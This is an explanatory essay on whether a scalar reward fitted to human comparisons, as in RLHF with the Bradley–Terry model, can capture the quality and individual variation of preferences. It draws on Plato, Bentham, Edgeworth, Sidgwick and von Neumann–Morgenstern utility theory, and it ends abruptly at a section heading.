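# Whether a single scalar reward can represent the quality and individual variation of human preferences

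## What a scalar reward is and how it is fitted to comparisons

A scalar reward is a single real number that represents how good an outcome is, with higher numbers meaning better outcomes. The outcome can be a position in a game, a robot's attempt at a backflip or an answer to a question. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns by trial and error to make its reward as large as possible. Many practitioners accept the reward hypothesis, which claims that any goal can be expressed as maximizing such a reward. For most of the field's history, engineers specified the reward themselves, using measures such as points scored or distance covered. Nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer in conversation, so the companies that build conversational AI systems fit the reward to choices that people make.

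The idea that value comes in amounts on one scale goes back at least to Plato, who examined it. Jeremy Bentham built a moral theory on it in the late eighteenth century, and John Stuart Mill, who was brought up on that theory, replied that pleasures differ in quality as well as amount. Others have held that what is good for someone depends on temperament and habit. People also disagree in their judgments, about poems as much as about politics. A reward model, which is a trained function that gives a scalar reward to an answer or outcome, returns only one number, and there is dispute over how well that number can represent these differences.

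### What the number can mean

Suppose Maria prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water. A utility function for her is any rule that gives a higher number to whatever she prefers. It could assign tea, coffee and water the numbers 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 5 and 4. The numbers record her ranking and need not measure a feeling.

Numbers like Maria's form an ordinal scale, which represents only order. Finishing places in a race, for example, are the same whether the winner led by a second or by a lap. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, differences are also comparable. The step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero point is set by convention.

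Reinforcement learning maximises average reward, so when outcomes are uncertain it needs an interval scale, on which the sizes of the gaps between numbers matter as well as their order. Suppose Maria prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, and is offered either a certain coffee or a coin toss between tea and water. If tea, coffee and water are scored 3, 2 and 1, the toss is worth 2 on average, the same as the coffee. If they are scored 100, 5 and 4, the toss is worth 52 and the coffee 5. Both sets of scores give the same ranking, but a system trained on the first would be indifferent between the two offers, while a system trained on the second would choose the toss.

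### From choices to a trained system

The survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes scores that people give directly as often poorly calibrated, more tiring to produce than comparisons and more prone to inconsistency between annotators. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) therefore usually starts from pairwise comparisons, in which a person states which of two options they prefer.

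Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled this approach up to deep neural networks. They showed a person two video clips, each a second or two long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which was better. One network learned a reward from the choices while another learned to maximize that reward, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a backflip. The person could also call two clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or say they could not compare them. The database excluded pairs the person could not compare. That is reasonable for robot clips, but the reward network still gives both clips a number, so either one scores higher or they tie.

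The best-known application of this method to language models is InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, first fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, on answers that people had written. Contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. Each ranking was split into pairs, which gave six pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. A reward model learned to give the preferred answer in each pair the higher score. This model was a language model whose final layer had been replaced by one that outputs a single number. Finally, the fine-tuned GPT-3 wrote answers to prompts, the reward model scored them, and GPT-3 was trained to write answers that score higher. A penalty for drifting too far from its starting point limited how much it could exploit flaws in the reward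 model.

The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and they preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a GPT-3 with 175 billion. So a single number, though it may lose information, carries enough to improve a system a great deal in the judgement of the people who made the comparisons. This is a weaker claim than that the number represents their values. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) makes the same distinction, and treats reward models as targets for optimisation rather than accurate representations of what people value.

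### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how the two are related. The standard one goes back to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Every option has a positive strength, and the odds that A beats B are A's strength divided by B's. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of his course on RLHF, shows how to get from strengths to rewards: write each strength as *e* raised to the power of a score *r*, which can be any real number, and the chance that a person prefers A to B becomes

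$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap between the scores. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare the formula to chess's Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. They adjusted the formula by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes at a constant rate even when one clip is far better.

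To fit the scores, one picks those that make the observed choices as probable as possible. For a single comparison that means making the following loss small:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

If the model scores the chosen answer 1 higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the chosen answer 1 lower, the loss is 1.31. Training raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's score in proportion to the probability the model gave to the opposite choice, so an unlikely result changes the scores much more than a likely one. These changes cancel out when the scores predict as many wins for each option as people gave it. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model and its extensions* credits Stephen Fienberg with showing this condition in 1979. The condition holds exactly if each option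 has its own score, but only approximately in a neural network, where the scores of similar answers move together.

Both formulas use only the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to every score changes neither the predictions nor the loss, and no number of comparisons can determine where zero lies. Ouyang and colleagues chose a zero by shifting the scores until the human-written answers averaged 0. Since people compare answers to the same prompt, adding a different constant for each prompt would not change the fit either. The comparisons therefore cannot determine whether a good answer to one prompt is better than a good answer to another. Some uses of the score need that information. For example, Lambert describes a way of choosing training data that pools the answers to all prompts and keeps the highest-scoring ones, and warns that it can favour easy prompts.

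The logistic formula fixes the unit of the scores, because doubling every score changes the predictions. A predicted 73% chance that someone prefers one response to another, for example, becomes 88%. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference-learning methods, therefore goes a little too far when it calls the reward "scale-free" because only differences count. If the formula describes people's choices correctly, the scores form an interval scale, with an arbitrary zero like that of Celsius.

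The unit of the fitted scale measures how reliably people choose one option over another, which can differ from how strongly they prefer it. *Open Problems* gives an example in which an evaluator always sees actions of type A as worth 1. Actions of type B are worth 10, but the evaluator notices this only 40% of the time and otherwise takes them to be worth 0. The evaluator therefore prefers A in 60% of comparisons, which puts A about 0.4 above B on the fitted scale, although B is worth 4 on average even if it counts as 0 whenever the evaluator misses its value. Some developers have also asked how strong each preference is. For Llama 2, Meta added a margin to the loss so that strongly preferred answers would score further ahead. According to Lambert, Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the gains shrank at larger scale.

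### Three answers, three rates

If people prefer answer A to answer B 73% of the time, A's score is 1 higher than B's. If they also prefer B to C 73% of the time, B's score is 1 higher than C's. A's score is then 2 higher than C's, so the model must predict that people prefer A to C 88% of the time, even though nobody has compared the two yet. The odds multiply, so odds of 2.7 to 1 for each of the first two pairs give odds of 7.4 to 1 for A over C. People's actual preferences between A and C may differ from this prediction.

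Suppose they prefer A to C only 60% of the time. With 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins 73 + 60 = 133 times, B 27 + 73 = 100 times, and C 27 + 40 = 67 times. To reproduce these totals, the fit moves the answers closer together, until A is 0.46 above B and B is 0.46 above C.

| Comparison | What people do | What the first two rates imply | Best fit to all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 73% | 73% | 61% |
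| B over C | 73% | 73% | 61% |
| A over C | 60% | 88% | 72% |

The fitted scores match every total but are off by about 12 points on every pair. More data would not help, because a million comparisons at the same rates would give the same scores.

The scores rank A above B and B above C, which matches people's preferences in all three pairs. But they fail as an interval scale, because no spacing of three points on a line reproduces the three rates under this formula. A system that only had to pick the best of the three would still choose correctly, but one that compared a gamble between A and C with a certain B would rely on gaps between scores that don't match anyone's choices.

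The fit is worse when preferences form a cycle. If people preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, each 73% of the time, and each pair were compared 100 times, every answer would win 100 of its 200 comparisons. The fit would give all three the same score and predict 50% for every pair. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) presents a 1963 argument by Bühlmann and Huber that traces this failure to the model's use of the data only through each option's total wins. Reversing one win of A over B, one of B over C and one of C over A leaves those totals unchanged, so the model cannot detect the change. Among models that treat comparisons as independent, only Bradley–Terry has this property. Because the fit depends only on total wins, a score fitted to evenly spread comparisons also ranks options by their Borda count, the average rate at which each wins against the others.

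### Reward models in 2026

The reward models in use have become more varied. Raheja and Pochhi (January 2026) still call the pipeline of demonstrations, comparisons and reinforcement learning canonical, but they also cover methods such as direct preference optimization, which keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but computes the score from the language model's own probabilities instead of training a separate reward model. *CDRRM* (March 2026) reports a shift towards generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before giving a judgement, sometimes using a rubric of explicit criteria. A written critique can address separately the qualities that a single score combines, but the judgement must still be converted to a number if it is used for reinforcement learning.

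### One question or three

Asking whether a scalar reward can represent human preferences runs together three questions that may well have different answers.

Even one person's values at one time may not fit on a single scale. She may want an answer to be helpful, true and harmless, and these can conflict. Ouyang and colleagues faced this conflict when users asked for something potentially harmful. They put helpfulness to the user first for the training data, but asked contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A contractor comparing the same two answers could correctly choose a different one under each instruction. Either instruction can produce a single score for each answer, but that score doesn't determine which instruction to use. Lambert writes in *The Nature of Preferences* that a model of preferences at best compresses many dimensions into one.

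A person's preferences also change, so a scale that fits her today may not fit her next year, or even at the end of an afternoon of labelling. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning was developed with fixed rewards for a given state and action, whereas people's preferences drift with experience, and that the usual method treats a long run of judgements by one annotator as independent of each other. Fitting a separate scale at each date would describe her accurately but leave open which scale a system should serve. That question is pressing if the system's own behaviour is among the things that change her preferences.

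When many people's comparisons are pooled, a 73% rate for A over B can mean that everyone picks A about three times in four, or that 73% of people always pick A and the other 27% always pick B. The fitted reward gap is 1 in both cases, but it describes each person well in the first and no one in the second. The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 73% of the time, and *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* collects agreement rates from 63% to 77% across several projects. Such figures alone cannot show whether individuals waver or hold different fixed preferences. *Open Problems* objects that current methods treat all of the disagreement as noise, so the majority wins.

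A reward model can misrepresent preferences because its inputs leave something out or because its output is a single number. InstructGPT's reward model receives a prompt and an answer, but no information about who is asking or who did the comparing. Researchers call such missing influences hidden context. Suppose a restaurant rates each dish with one number, and one diner loves chilli while another cannot stand it. No single rating of the curry suits both. If the rating function also receives the diner's name, it can give each of them a suitable rating while still returning one number per dish. Now suppose a diner finds the curry neither better nor worse than the fruit tart, and not equal to it either. Adding her name does not help, because if her verdict is right, no pair of numbers can express it. The function would have to return something other than a number.

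*Open Problems* calls the standard approach "doubly-misspecified", once for the individual and once for society. For the individual, it points out that the model's inputs leave out relevant context, and it questions whether a reward, the model's output, is the right form for human preferences at all. Developers can in principle fix the inputs by recording who compared what, and when, though this requires more data and reduces privacy. But even with perfect inputs, a system that has to give everyone the same answer needs some way to combine people's separate scores, and each person's score has its own arbitrary zero and a unit that reflects how consistently that person chooses.

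## The case that value is one quantity

Quantitative hedonism is the view that pleasure is the only good and that its value depends only on its amount, with pain counting as a negative amount. If it is true, one number can represent value without loss, because there is only one thing to represent. This holds even when people enjoy different things. A curry may give one diner great pleasure and another none, but both results are amounts of pleasure.

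### Plato's art of measurement

An early argument that value is one quantity appears in Plato's *Protagoras* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924). Socrates observes that most people believe someone can know what is best and still do something worse because pleasure overcomes them. He argues that nobody who treats pleasure as the only good can consistently believe this.

Socrates begins with the pleasures of food, drink and sex taken to excess, which most people call bad because they later cause disease and poverty, which are painful. Physical training, military service and surgery hurt, but people call them good because they later bring health, safety and wealth, which give pleasure or relieve pain. When pressed, most people can name no end beyond pleasure and the relief of pain. For them, then, "good" and "pleasant" are two names for one thing, so Socrates substitutes one for the other. The claim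 that a man does something bad because pleasure overcomes him becomes the claim that he does something bad because the good overcomes him, which is absurd. Socrates can make sense of it only if the man has accepted a larger evil in exchange for a smaller good, which is a mistake about amounts.

The mistake is easy to make because near pleasures look larger than distant ones, just as near objects do. Suppose an evening's drinking gives pleasure worth 6 and causes an illness worth −10, which looks like only −4 from a day away. The drinker expects to gain 2 but actually loses 4. Socrates recommends choosing like a practised weigher, who puts pleasures and pains in the scales and allows for their distance. An art of measurement would correct these appearances, and people would stop changing their minds as things came closer. Plato has Socrates conclude that what people call being overcome by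 pleasure is ignorance of how to measure.

The argument depends on there being only one kind of good, so that the better choice contains more of everything a man wanted from the worse one. If friendship and drink are good in different ways, he can correctly judge that friendship matters more and still miss what he gives up. But Socrates takes the premise of a single good from what most people would admit under questioning, and Protagoras at first rejects it, saying that some pleasant things are not good. Anyone who can name an end other than pleasure, such as honour, can reject it too.

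### Bentham's calculus

Jeremy Bentham asserted the premise outright. He opened *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) by claiming that pain and pleasure are mankind's two "sovereign masters", which determine what people do and set the standard for what they ought to do. A legislator who works with pleasures and pains therefore needs to know how much each is worth.

In his fourth chapter, Bentham makes the value of a pleasure depend on its intensity, duration, certainty and propinquity, or nearness in time. To judge an act, he adds fecundity, the chance that more feelings of the same kind will follow, and purity, the chance that feelings of the opposite kind will not. The seventh dimension is extent, the number of people affected. One adds up the pleasures the act gives one person, both immediate and later, and subtracts the pains, then repeats this for everyone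 else the act affects and adds up the results.

Suppose Maria is choosing between a late party and cooking dinner at home, and rates the intensity of each feeling per hour. Bentham does not say how to combine intensity, duration and certainty, but the natural reading is that we multiply them. Everything happens within a day, so we can leave out propinquity, or how soon each feeling comes.

| | Party | Dinner at home |
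|---|---|---|
| Immediate pleasure | 6 × 4 hours = 24 | 4 × 3 hours = 12 |
| Later effects | Hangover: −5 × 2 hours × 60% chance = −6 | Good leftovers: 2 × 1 hour × 50% chance = 1 |
| Balance for Maria | 18 | 13 |
| Effect on someone else | Neighbour kept awake: −5 × 2 hours = −10 | Flatmate fed: 3 × 3 hours = 9 |
| Balance for everyone | 8 | 22 |

Maria would choose the party if she counted only herself, and dinner if she counted everyone. The table also shows where a critic might disagree with her. The critic might think that a hangover is more likely than 60%, or that the neighbour sleeps more heavily than she assumed, and either change would alter the total by a definite amount.

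Maria could check the hours and the chances, but the intensities are invented, and Bentham offers no unit for them. He thought people should keep the whole procedure in mind and come as close to it as they could, though he did not expect them to carry it out before every moral judgement or law. He also claimed that people already reason this way when their own interests are clear, and gave the price of land as an example. An estate is worth more if the buyer will hold it longer, is more certain to get it and will get it sooner. But Bentham concedes that buyers never consider the intensity of the pleasure, because it depends on what each owner will do with the land. His example therefore supports counting duration, certainty and nearness, but not intensity, which the calculus needs in order to measure pleasure.

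### Thirty-two circumstances

Bentham proposed the calculus while recognising that people enjoy different things. In his sixth chapter he lists 32 circumstances that affect how much pleasure or pain a cause gives a particular person. They include health, strength, knowledge, religious feeling, money and "habitual occupations". Two of them are what he calls the radical frame of body and of mind, meaning the temperament a person is born with. Eight more, among them age, rank, education and climate, are secondary, because they work only by changing the others. Education, for example, affects what people enjoy by changing their knowledge and inclinations.

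Bentham distinguishes the quantum of a person's sensibility, which is how strongly they feel in general, from its bias, which is what affects them most. One man gets most pleasure from tastes and another from sounds. Two men may suffer equally from the same injury, though one feels more grief and the other more resentment. So Bentham accepts that feelings differ in character, and his theory requires only that their amounts be comparable.

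He also gives habit a large role. He says that many desires would not exist without earlier enjoyment, and that a punishment hurts more if it stops someone from doing what they regularly do. The list matters in practice partly because a legislator who sets the same fine or prison term for everyone may cause some people far more pain than intended and others far less.

On this theory, individual variation changes how much pleasure a thing gives, but not what makes the pleasure valuable. In a reward model, the 32 circumstances would be inputs, and the output would still be a single number. A model that receives only a prompt and an answer omits nearly all of them, but Bentham would treat that as missing information rather than an objection to scalar value.

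Bentham admitted that a judge could find out about someone's health, finances, occupations and family ties, but could hardly measure their firmness of mind or moral sensibility except by inferring them from visible facts such as age, sex and rank. The chapter also shows how badly such inference can go, since he asserts without measurements that women are commonly inferior to men in strength of intellect and that people of higher rank generally feel more.

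### Edgeworth's smallest steps

Bentham's calculus lacked a unit for the intensity of pleasure, and the economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth proposed one. By the 1870s experimenters such as Gustav Fechner were measuring sensation by the smallest change a person can notice, such as the least weight that must be added to a load before the person carrying it can tell. In *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), Edgeworth extended this method to pleasure. He took as an axiom that all pleasures can be measured on a single scale, and he proposed that every just-perceivable increase in pleasure count as equal, whatever the pleasure and whoever feels it.

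Suppose it takes ten such steps to get from indifference to the pleasure of a concert, and five to get to the pleasure of a warm bath. An hour of the concert for one person is then worth two hours in the bath, or an hour in the bath for two people. Total happiness is the sum of these steps over all moments and all people, which Edgeworth wrote as an integral:

$$\iiint dp\,dt\,dn$$

Here *dp* is the smallest perceivable step of pleasure, *dt* an instant and *dn* an individual. He offered the rule as a practical principle and admitted that one could question whether it makes one pleasure literally a multiple of another.

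Edgeworth also held that people differ in their capacity for pleasure. One person has more capacity than another if they get more pleasure both from the same resources and from each addition to them. He assumed that each extra unit of resources adds less pleasure than the one before. To maximise total pleasure, people of equal capacity should then receive equal shares, and people of greater capacity should receive more. For example, if pleasure rises with the logarithm of resources and Ann's capacity is twice Ben's, the best division of 90 units gives Ann 60 and Ben 30, because one more unit would then add the same pleasure for either of them. Edgeworth concluded that in a famine even people of unequal capacity should receive nearly equal shares, because no refined pleasure can make up for extreme privation.

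*Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025) places this work in a larger project to base utilitarianism, the theory that one should bring about the greatest total happiness, on evolutionary biology and the measurement of sensation. The biology is the weakest part of the project. Edgeworth believed that capacity for pleasure generally rises with evolution and that one can already roughly tell who has more of it, but he admitted that some of his applications rested on supposed rather than measured differences.

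Edgeworth's unit has a problem even apart from the biology. Suppose a wine lover can distinguish forty levels of enjoyment between indifference and delight, and her friend can distinguish ten. Edgeworth's rule makes her delight worth four times her friend's. She may feel four times as much, or she may only be better at telling her states apart. The Bradley–Terry unit, which measures how reliably a person chooses, has a similar weakness. Edgeworth later argued that if one just-noticeable step were more pleasant than another, the larger would have to contain at least two steps. That may work for one person, who can compare the two steps, but nobody can feel both the wine lover's step and her friend's.

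### Sidgwick's reduction of quality to quantity

John Stuart Mill tried to keep hedonism while letting some pleasures count as higher in kind. Henry Sidgwick argued in *Methods of Ethics* (first published in 1874) that this cannot be done consistently. He reasoned that we call all pleasures by one name because they share the property of being pleasant, so we can compare them in that respect. Someone who seeks only pleasure must always prefer the more pleasant to the less.

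Someone who says that the pleasure of returned affection is better in quality than the pleasure of eating may mean that affection is more pleasant, which is a claim about quantity. If they mean that affection is nobler although less pleasant, they are counting nobility as a good in addition to pleasure and are no longer hedonists. Sidgwick allows that people who call a pleasure inferior are often making a sensible point about quantity, since a pleasure may be mixed with pain or lead to pain later, and a strong sensation can be less pleasant than a delicate one. He summed up the position in a line he attributed to Bentham, that for equal quantities of pleasure the children's game of push-pin is as good as poetry. The line follows from the view, although Bentham never wrote it in that form.

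The argument shows that a consistent hedonist must give quality no weight of its own, but it does not give people who think nobility matters a reason to become hedonists.

Sidgwick also stated what kind of quantity the view needs. He wrote that pleasures and pains must stand in definite ratios, or they could not form parts of a total. If one pleasure is twice as intense as another, the weaker one must balance it by lasting twice as long. He did not rule out that the smallest amount of one pleasure might outweigh any amount of another, in which case the calculation could simply ignore the lesser pleasure, but he thought ordinary reasoning assumes that all ratios are finite. There must also be a real zero, a neutral state from which pleasure counts upwards and pain downwards.

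Bentham's totals need a ratio scale, which has a natural zero, as weight does. A fitted reward doesn't provide one, because its zero is arbitrary. Shifting the zero in Bentham's calculus would change the gap between Maria's two options. Adding 5 to the hourly intensities of her immediate pleasures would add 20 to the party's total and 15 to the dinner's, because the party lasts an hour longer.

### What the view gains

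If value is one quantity, every conflict between goods has an answer. A town choosing between a library and a swimming pool can compare how much enjoyment each would give, and in principle there is an exchange rate between them, even if it is hard to find. In Sidgwick's theory, the pleasantness of the experiences determines the correct rate. A theory with several independent goods needs another basis for its exchange rates, or has to do without them.

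A single quantity also makes decisions easier to defend in public. Bentham wanted legislators and judges to work from a list of the circumstances that affect sensibility and a list of the available punishments, and to estimate how each circumstance alters the effect of each punishment. An official who does this has to state who will suffer, how much, and how likely that is, so critics can dispute a particular estimate. An official who appeals instead to what is noble or fitting may give them nothing so definite to dispute.

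The view also guarantees consistency. If A has a higher total than B, and B has a higher total than C, then A has a higher total than C, so a chooser who follows the totals will never prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Any rule that gives each option one number has this advantage, even if it assigns the numbers at random, but hedonism also gives a reason to think that the numbers measure something.

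### Whether pleasures have anything in common

In a footnote to his list of circumstances, Bentham describes "pain" and "pleasure" as "names of homogeneous real entities". His calculus depends on this, because if the pleasure of a beer and the pleasure of a proof have nothing in common, adding their amounts makes no more sense than adding a temperature to a length.

Philosophers call the main challenge the heterogeneity objection. Feldman, in *Utilitarianism, hedonism, and desert*, denies that any single feeling of pleasure is common to all enjoyable experiences. Moen (2012), in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, quotes Feldman's comparison of the warm, drowsy pleasure of sunbathing with the cold, invigorating pleasure of a beer on a hot day, which do not feel at all alike. Moen traces the objection to Plato's *Philebus*, where Socrates says only a fool would think the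 pleasures of the wise and of the foolish are alike. Plato thus gave Socrates an early argument that pleasures may have no common measure, as well as the best-known ancient argument for measuring them.

One reply is that pleasures are alike in being wanted. Heathwood (2006), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, argues that a sensation is a pleasure if the person feeling it wants to be feeling it for its own sake. Someone cleaning a cut with alcohol may want it to sting because the sting shows that the alcohol is working, but that does not make the sting a pleasure. On this account, pleasures need not have any feeling in common. Pain is the opposite of pleasure because it is a sensation the person wants not to be feeling, and amounts of pleasure and pain can be compared because wants vary in strength.

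Moen thinks this reverses the order of explanation. People want pancakes because pancakes are pleasant. If being pleasant just is being wanted, then "I want them because they are pleasant" means "I want them because I want them". Heathwood can answer that explanations of desire have to stop somewhere. In his example, a man enters a pub to order a beer, orders it to drink it and drinks it to taste it, but has no further reason for wanting the taste. This answer is coherent, but it gives up the common thought that pleasure makes the taste worth wanting. The account has an advantage with acquired tastes. Moen grants that it easily explains why coffee can taste bad to a child and good to the same person as an adult, even if the flavour has not changed.

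The strength of a want may not match the amount of pleasure, which is a more serious difficulty for measurement. Sidgwick pointed out that exciting pleasures drive people to act out of proportion to how pleasant they are, while a person enjoying a warm bath may feel no urge to do anything. Being tickled is often hardly painful, yet it produces a strong urge to make it stop. Heathwood uses "desire" to mean favouring something, which need not involve an urge, so these cases don't refute him. But they mean that we can't measure a pleasure by how hard someone pursues it.

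Sidgwick looked for a feeling common to all pleasures and found none. He defined pleasure as a feeling that the person having it apprehends, at least implicitly, as desirable. Moen counts this as the earliest version of the view that pleasures share a response, but Shaver, in *Sidgwick on Pleasure*, distinguishes a feeling that appears desirable from one that is desired. A person can be strongly drawn to a feeling while recognising that it is not worth much.

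Other philosophers think the objection asks for the wrong kind of common feeling. Moen proposes that pleasantness is a dimension along which experiences vary, with pleasure on one side and pain on the other. Loudness is similar in that a drum can be louder than a flute, even though the two sound nothing alike and nobody hears loudness by itself. Cheong (2026), in a conference abstract, argues that the objection is persuasive mostly because it assumes that one must be able to isolate the common quality from the rest of the experience. Labukt (2012), in *Hedonic tone and the heterogeneity of pleasure*, finds no clear evidence, from introspection or science, that pleasures lack a shared quality. *Attitudinal and Phenomenological Theories of Pleasure* (2020) argues that pleasures may be pleasures both because of how they feel and because of the attitudes people have to them. These replies seem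 strong enough to show that pleasures could feel very different and still have something in common, but they do not show that anyone can measure it.

Sidgwick provides the most damaging evidence on that point. He reported that at a good dinner he often could not tell which dish or wine gave him more pleasure. His judgement wavered much more when he compared pleasures of different kinds, such as work with rest or scientific discovery with helping someone, and in most cases he could not decide with confidence. He also noted that at least one of the pleasures being compared is usually remembered or imagined, and that the remembered or imagined version may misrepresent the feeling.

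Sidgwick wavered more in comparing pleasures the more they differed in kind. A hedonist can reply that a quantity may exist even if people estimate it poorly, just as temperature existed before thermometers. But the wavering still matters for any method that infers amounts from choices. A Bradley–Terry model assigns similar values to two options when a person wavers between them, so a model fitted to Sidgwick's choices could miss a large difference in amount between pleasures of different kinds.

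Heathwood's account would make choices better evidence, because choices reveal what people want more directly than they reveal anything else. It also changes what the number measures, from how good an experience feels to how much someone favours it. Heathwood accepts that this turns a form of hedonism into a form of the theory that value consists in getting what one wants. But people also want things that are not experiences, such as for their children to do well after the parents die. If pleasure is valuable because people want it, it is hard to see why these other wants should count for nothing.

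## The case that a number need only record a ranking

People want many things besides pleasure, so one can drop pleasure from the theory and score options by what a person prefers. On this view, a score records an option's place in that person's ranking and doesn't measure anything in the option itself. A beer and a proof can be good in different ways and still receive scores, as long as the person can rank one against the other.

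In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) argue that a reward of 7 means nothing until one knows which preferences it expresses. They add that two sets of rewards can differ in every number but express the same preferences, just as "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" differ in form but describe the same event.

A consistent ranking of a few options can easily be turned into numbers, for example by giving each option one point for every option it beats. The heterogeneity objection does not apply to these scores, because they do not assume that the options share an ingredient. But they record only the order of the options, and reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between scores. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that the gaps can also be derived from preferences, by asking people to choose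 between gambles.

### The four axioms

Suppose Maria has a free Saturday and would most like to visit a friend in hospital, then to hear a concert, then to swim, and lastly to watch television at home. She values the visit out of loyalty, the concert for its beauty and the swim for her health, so these goods differ in kind. A gamble gives her each outcome with some probability, and a certain outcome counts as a gamble in which that outcome has a probability of 100%. Von Neumann and Morgenstern placed four conditions, or axioms, on preferences between gambles.

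Completeness requires that for any two gambles, Maria either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Bowling, Martin and colleagues stress in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) that indifference is different from having no preference. Completeness allows indifference, as when someone has compared an apple with a banana and would be equally happy with either. It excludes cases where someone has not made the comparison, as when they cannot say how justice compares with mercy.

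Transitivity requires that if Maria likes the visit at least as much as the concert, and the concert at least as much as the swim, then she likes the visit at least as much as the swim.

Independence requires that she ignore whatever two gambles have in common. Suppose one coin toss gives her the concert on heads, another gives her the swim on heads, and both give her television on tails. If she prefers the concert to the swim, she must prefer the first toss, because tails gives the same result in both. In symbols, for any gambles A, B and C and any probability *p* above 0 and below 1, she likes A at least as much as B exactly when she likes *p*A + (1−*p*)C at least as much as *p*B + (1−*p*)C.

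She ranks the concert between the visit and television, so continuity requires some probability *p* at which she is indifferent between having the concert for certain and taking a gamble that gives her the visit with probability *p* and television otherwise. People who hold that some goods outrank any amount of others may deny that such a probability exists.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u* for which she always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility:

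$$u(p_1x_1 + p_2x_2 + \dots) = p_1u(x_1) + p_2u(x_2) + \dots$$

Here each *x* is an outcome and each *p* is its probability.

### How a gamble fixes a score

To find Maria's scores, we give her favourite outcome, the visit, 100 and her least favourite, television, 0. We then offer her a choice between a guaranteed concert and a gamble that gives her either the visit or television. If she is indifferent when the chance of the visit is 70%, the concert scores 70. If she is indifferent at 40% for the swim and 60% for dinner with her flatmate, those outcomes score 40 and 60.

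These scores also predict choices she hasn't been asked about. Suppose she can have dinner for certain or let a coin toss decide between the concert and the swim. She likes dinner exactly as much as a 60% chance of the visit, the concert as much as a 70% chance, and the swim as much as a 40% chance. By independence, replacing each prize in the coin toss with a gamble she likes equally well leaves the toss just as good. The toss is therefore as good as a 55% chance of the visit, the average of 70% and 40%, so she should choose dinner. If she prefers the toss, her preferences violate one of the axioms.

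The choice of 0 and 100 was arbitrary. If television had scored 10 and the visit 60, the concert would have scored 45 and every prediction would be the same. The scores therefore form an interval scale. A score of 70 means only that Maria would exchange the concert for a 70% chance of the visit, not that the concert contains 70% as much of anything as the visit does. Von Neumann and Morgenstern remarked that they had practically defined utility as the quantity one may legitimately average.

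This scale is based on the risks Maria would take, so it can differ from a Bradley–Terry scale, which is based on how reliably she chooses. Suppose Maria chooses the visit over the concert 95% of the time, and the concert over television 95% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model then places the concert halfway between the other two, about 3 below the visit and 3 above television, although her gambles place it at 70 out of 100. People who label training data usually compare definite answers, not gambles between answers, so their choices cannot reveal this difference. The theorem shows that someone who obeys the axioms has a scale suitable for averaging, but it does not show that a reward model fitted to her comparisons will recover that scale.

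### Caution and the Allais paradox

The axioms allow ordinary caution about money. Someone may prefer a certain $1,000 to a 20% chance of $10,000, although the gamble pays $2,000 on average. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, her choice shows only that $10,000 has less than five times the utility of $1,000 for her.

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described choices that no utility function can fit. Imagine drawing one of 100 tickets, with these prizes:

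| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Option B | $1 million | $5 million | Nothing |
| Option C | Nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| Option D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people prefer A to B, because A is certain to make them rich, but prefer D to C, because both are unlikely to pay and D pays more. A and B differ only in the last 11 tickets, and C and D differ in the same way in those tickets. Independence therefore requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer C to D. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, preferring A to B means that 11% of the utility of $1 million is greater than 10% of the utility of $5 million, and preferring D to C means that it is smaller.

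A defender of the axioms can call these choices a mistake, or argue that the table describes the outcomes too coarsely. Drawing ticket 100 under option B means missing out on a million dollars that one could have had for certain, which may feel much worse than just winning nothing. If these count as different outcomes, the choices no longer violate independence. Separating them seems fair, since regret is a real feeling. But if any difference in circumstances could make a new outcome, no choice would ever violate the axioms and the scores would predict nothing. Counting regret as part of the outcome also means that a reward function needs information about the options a person gave up, as well as the one she got.

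### Sutton's reward hypothesis

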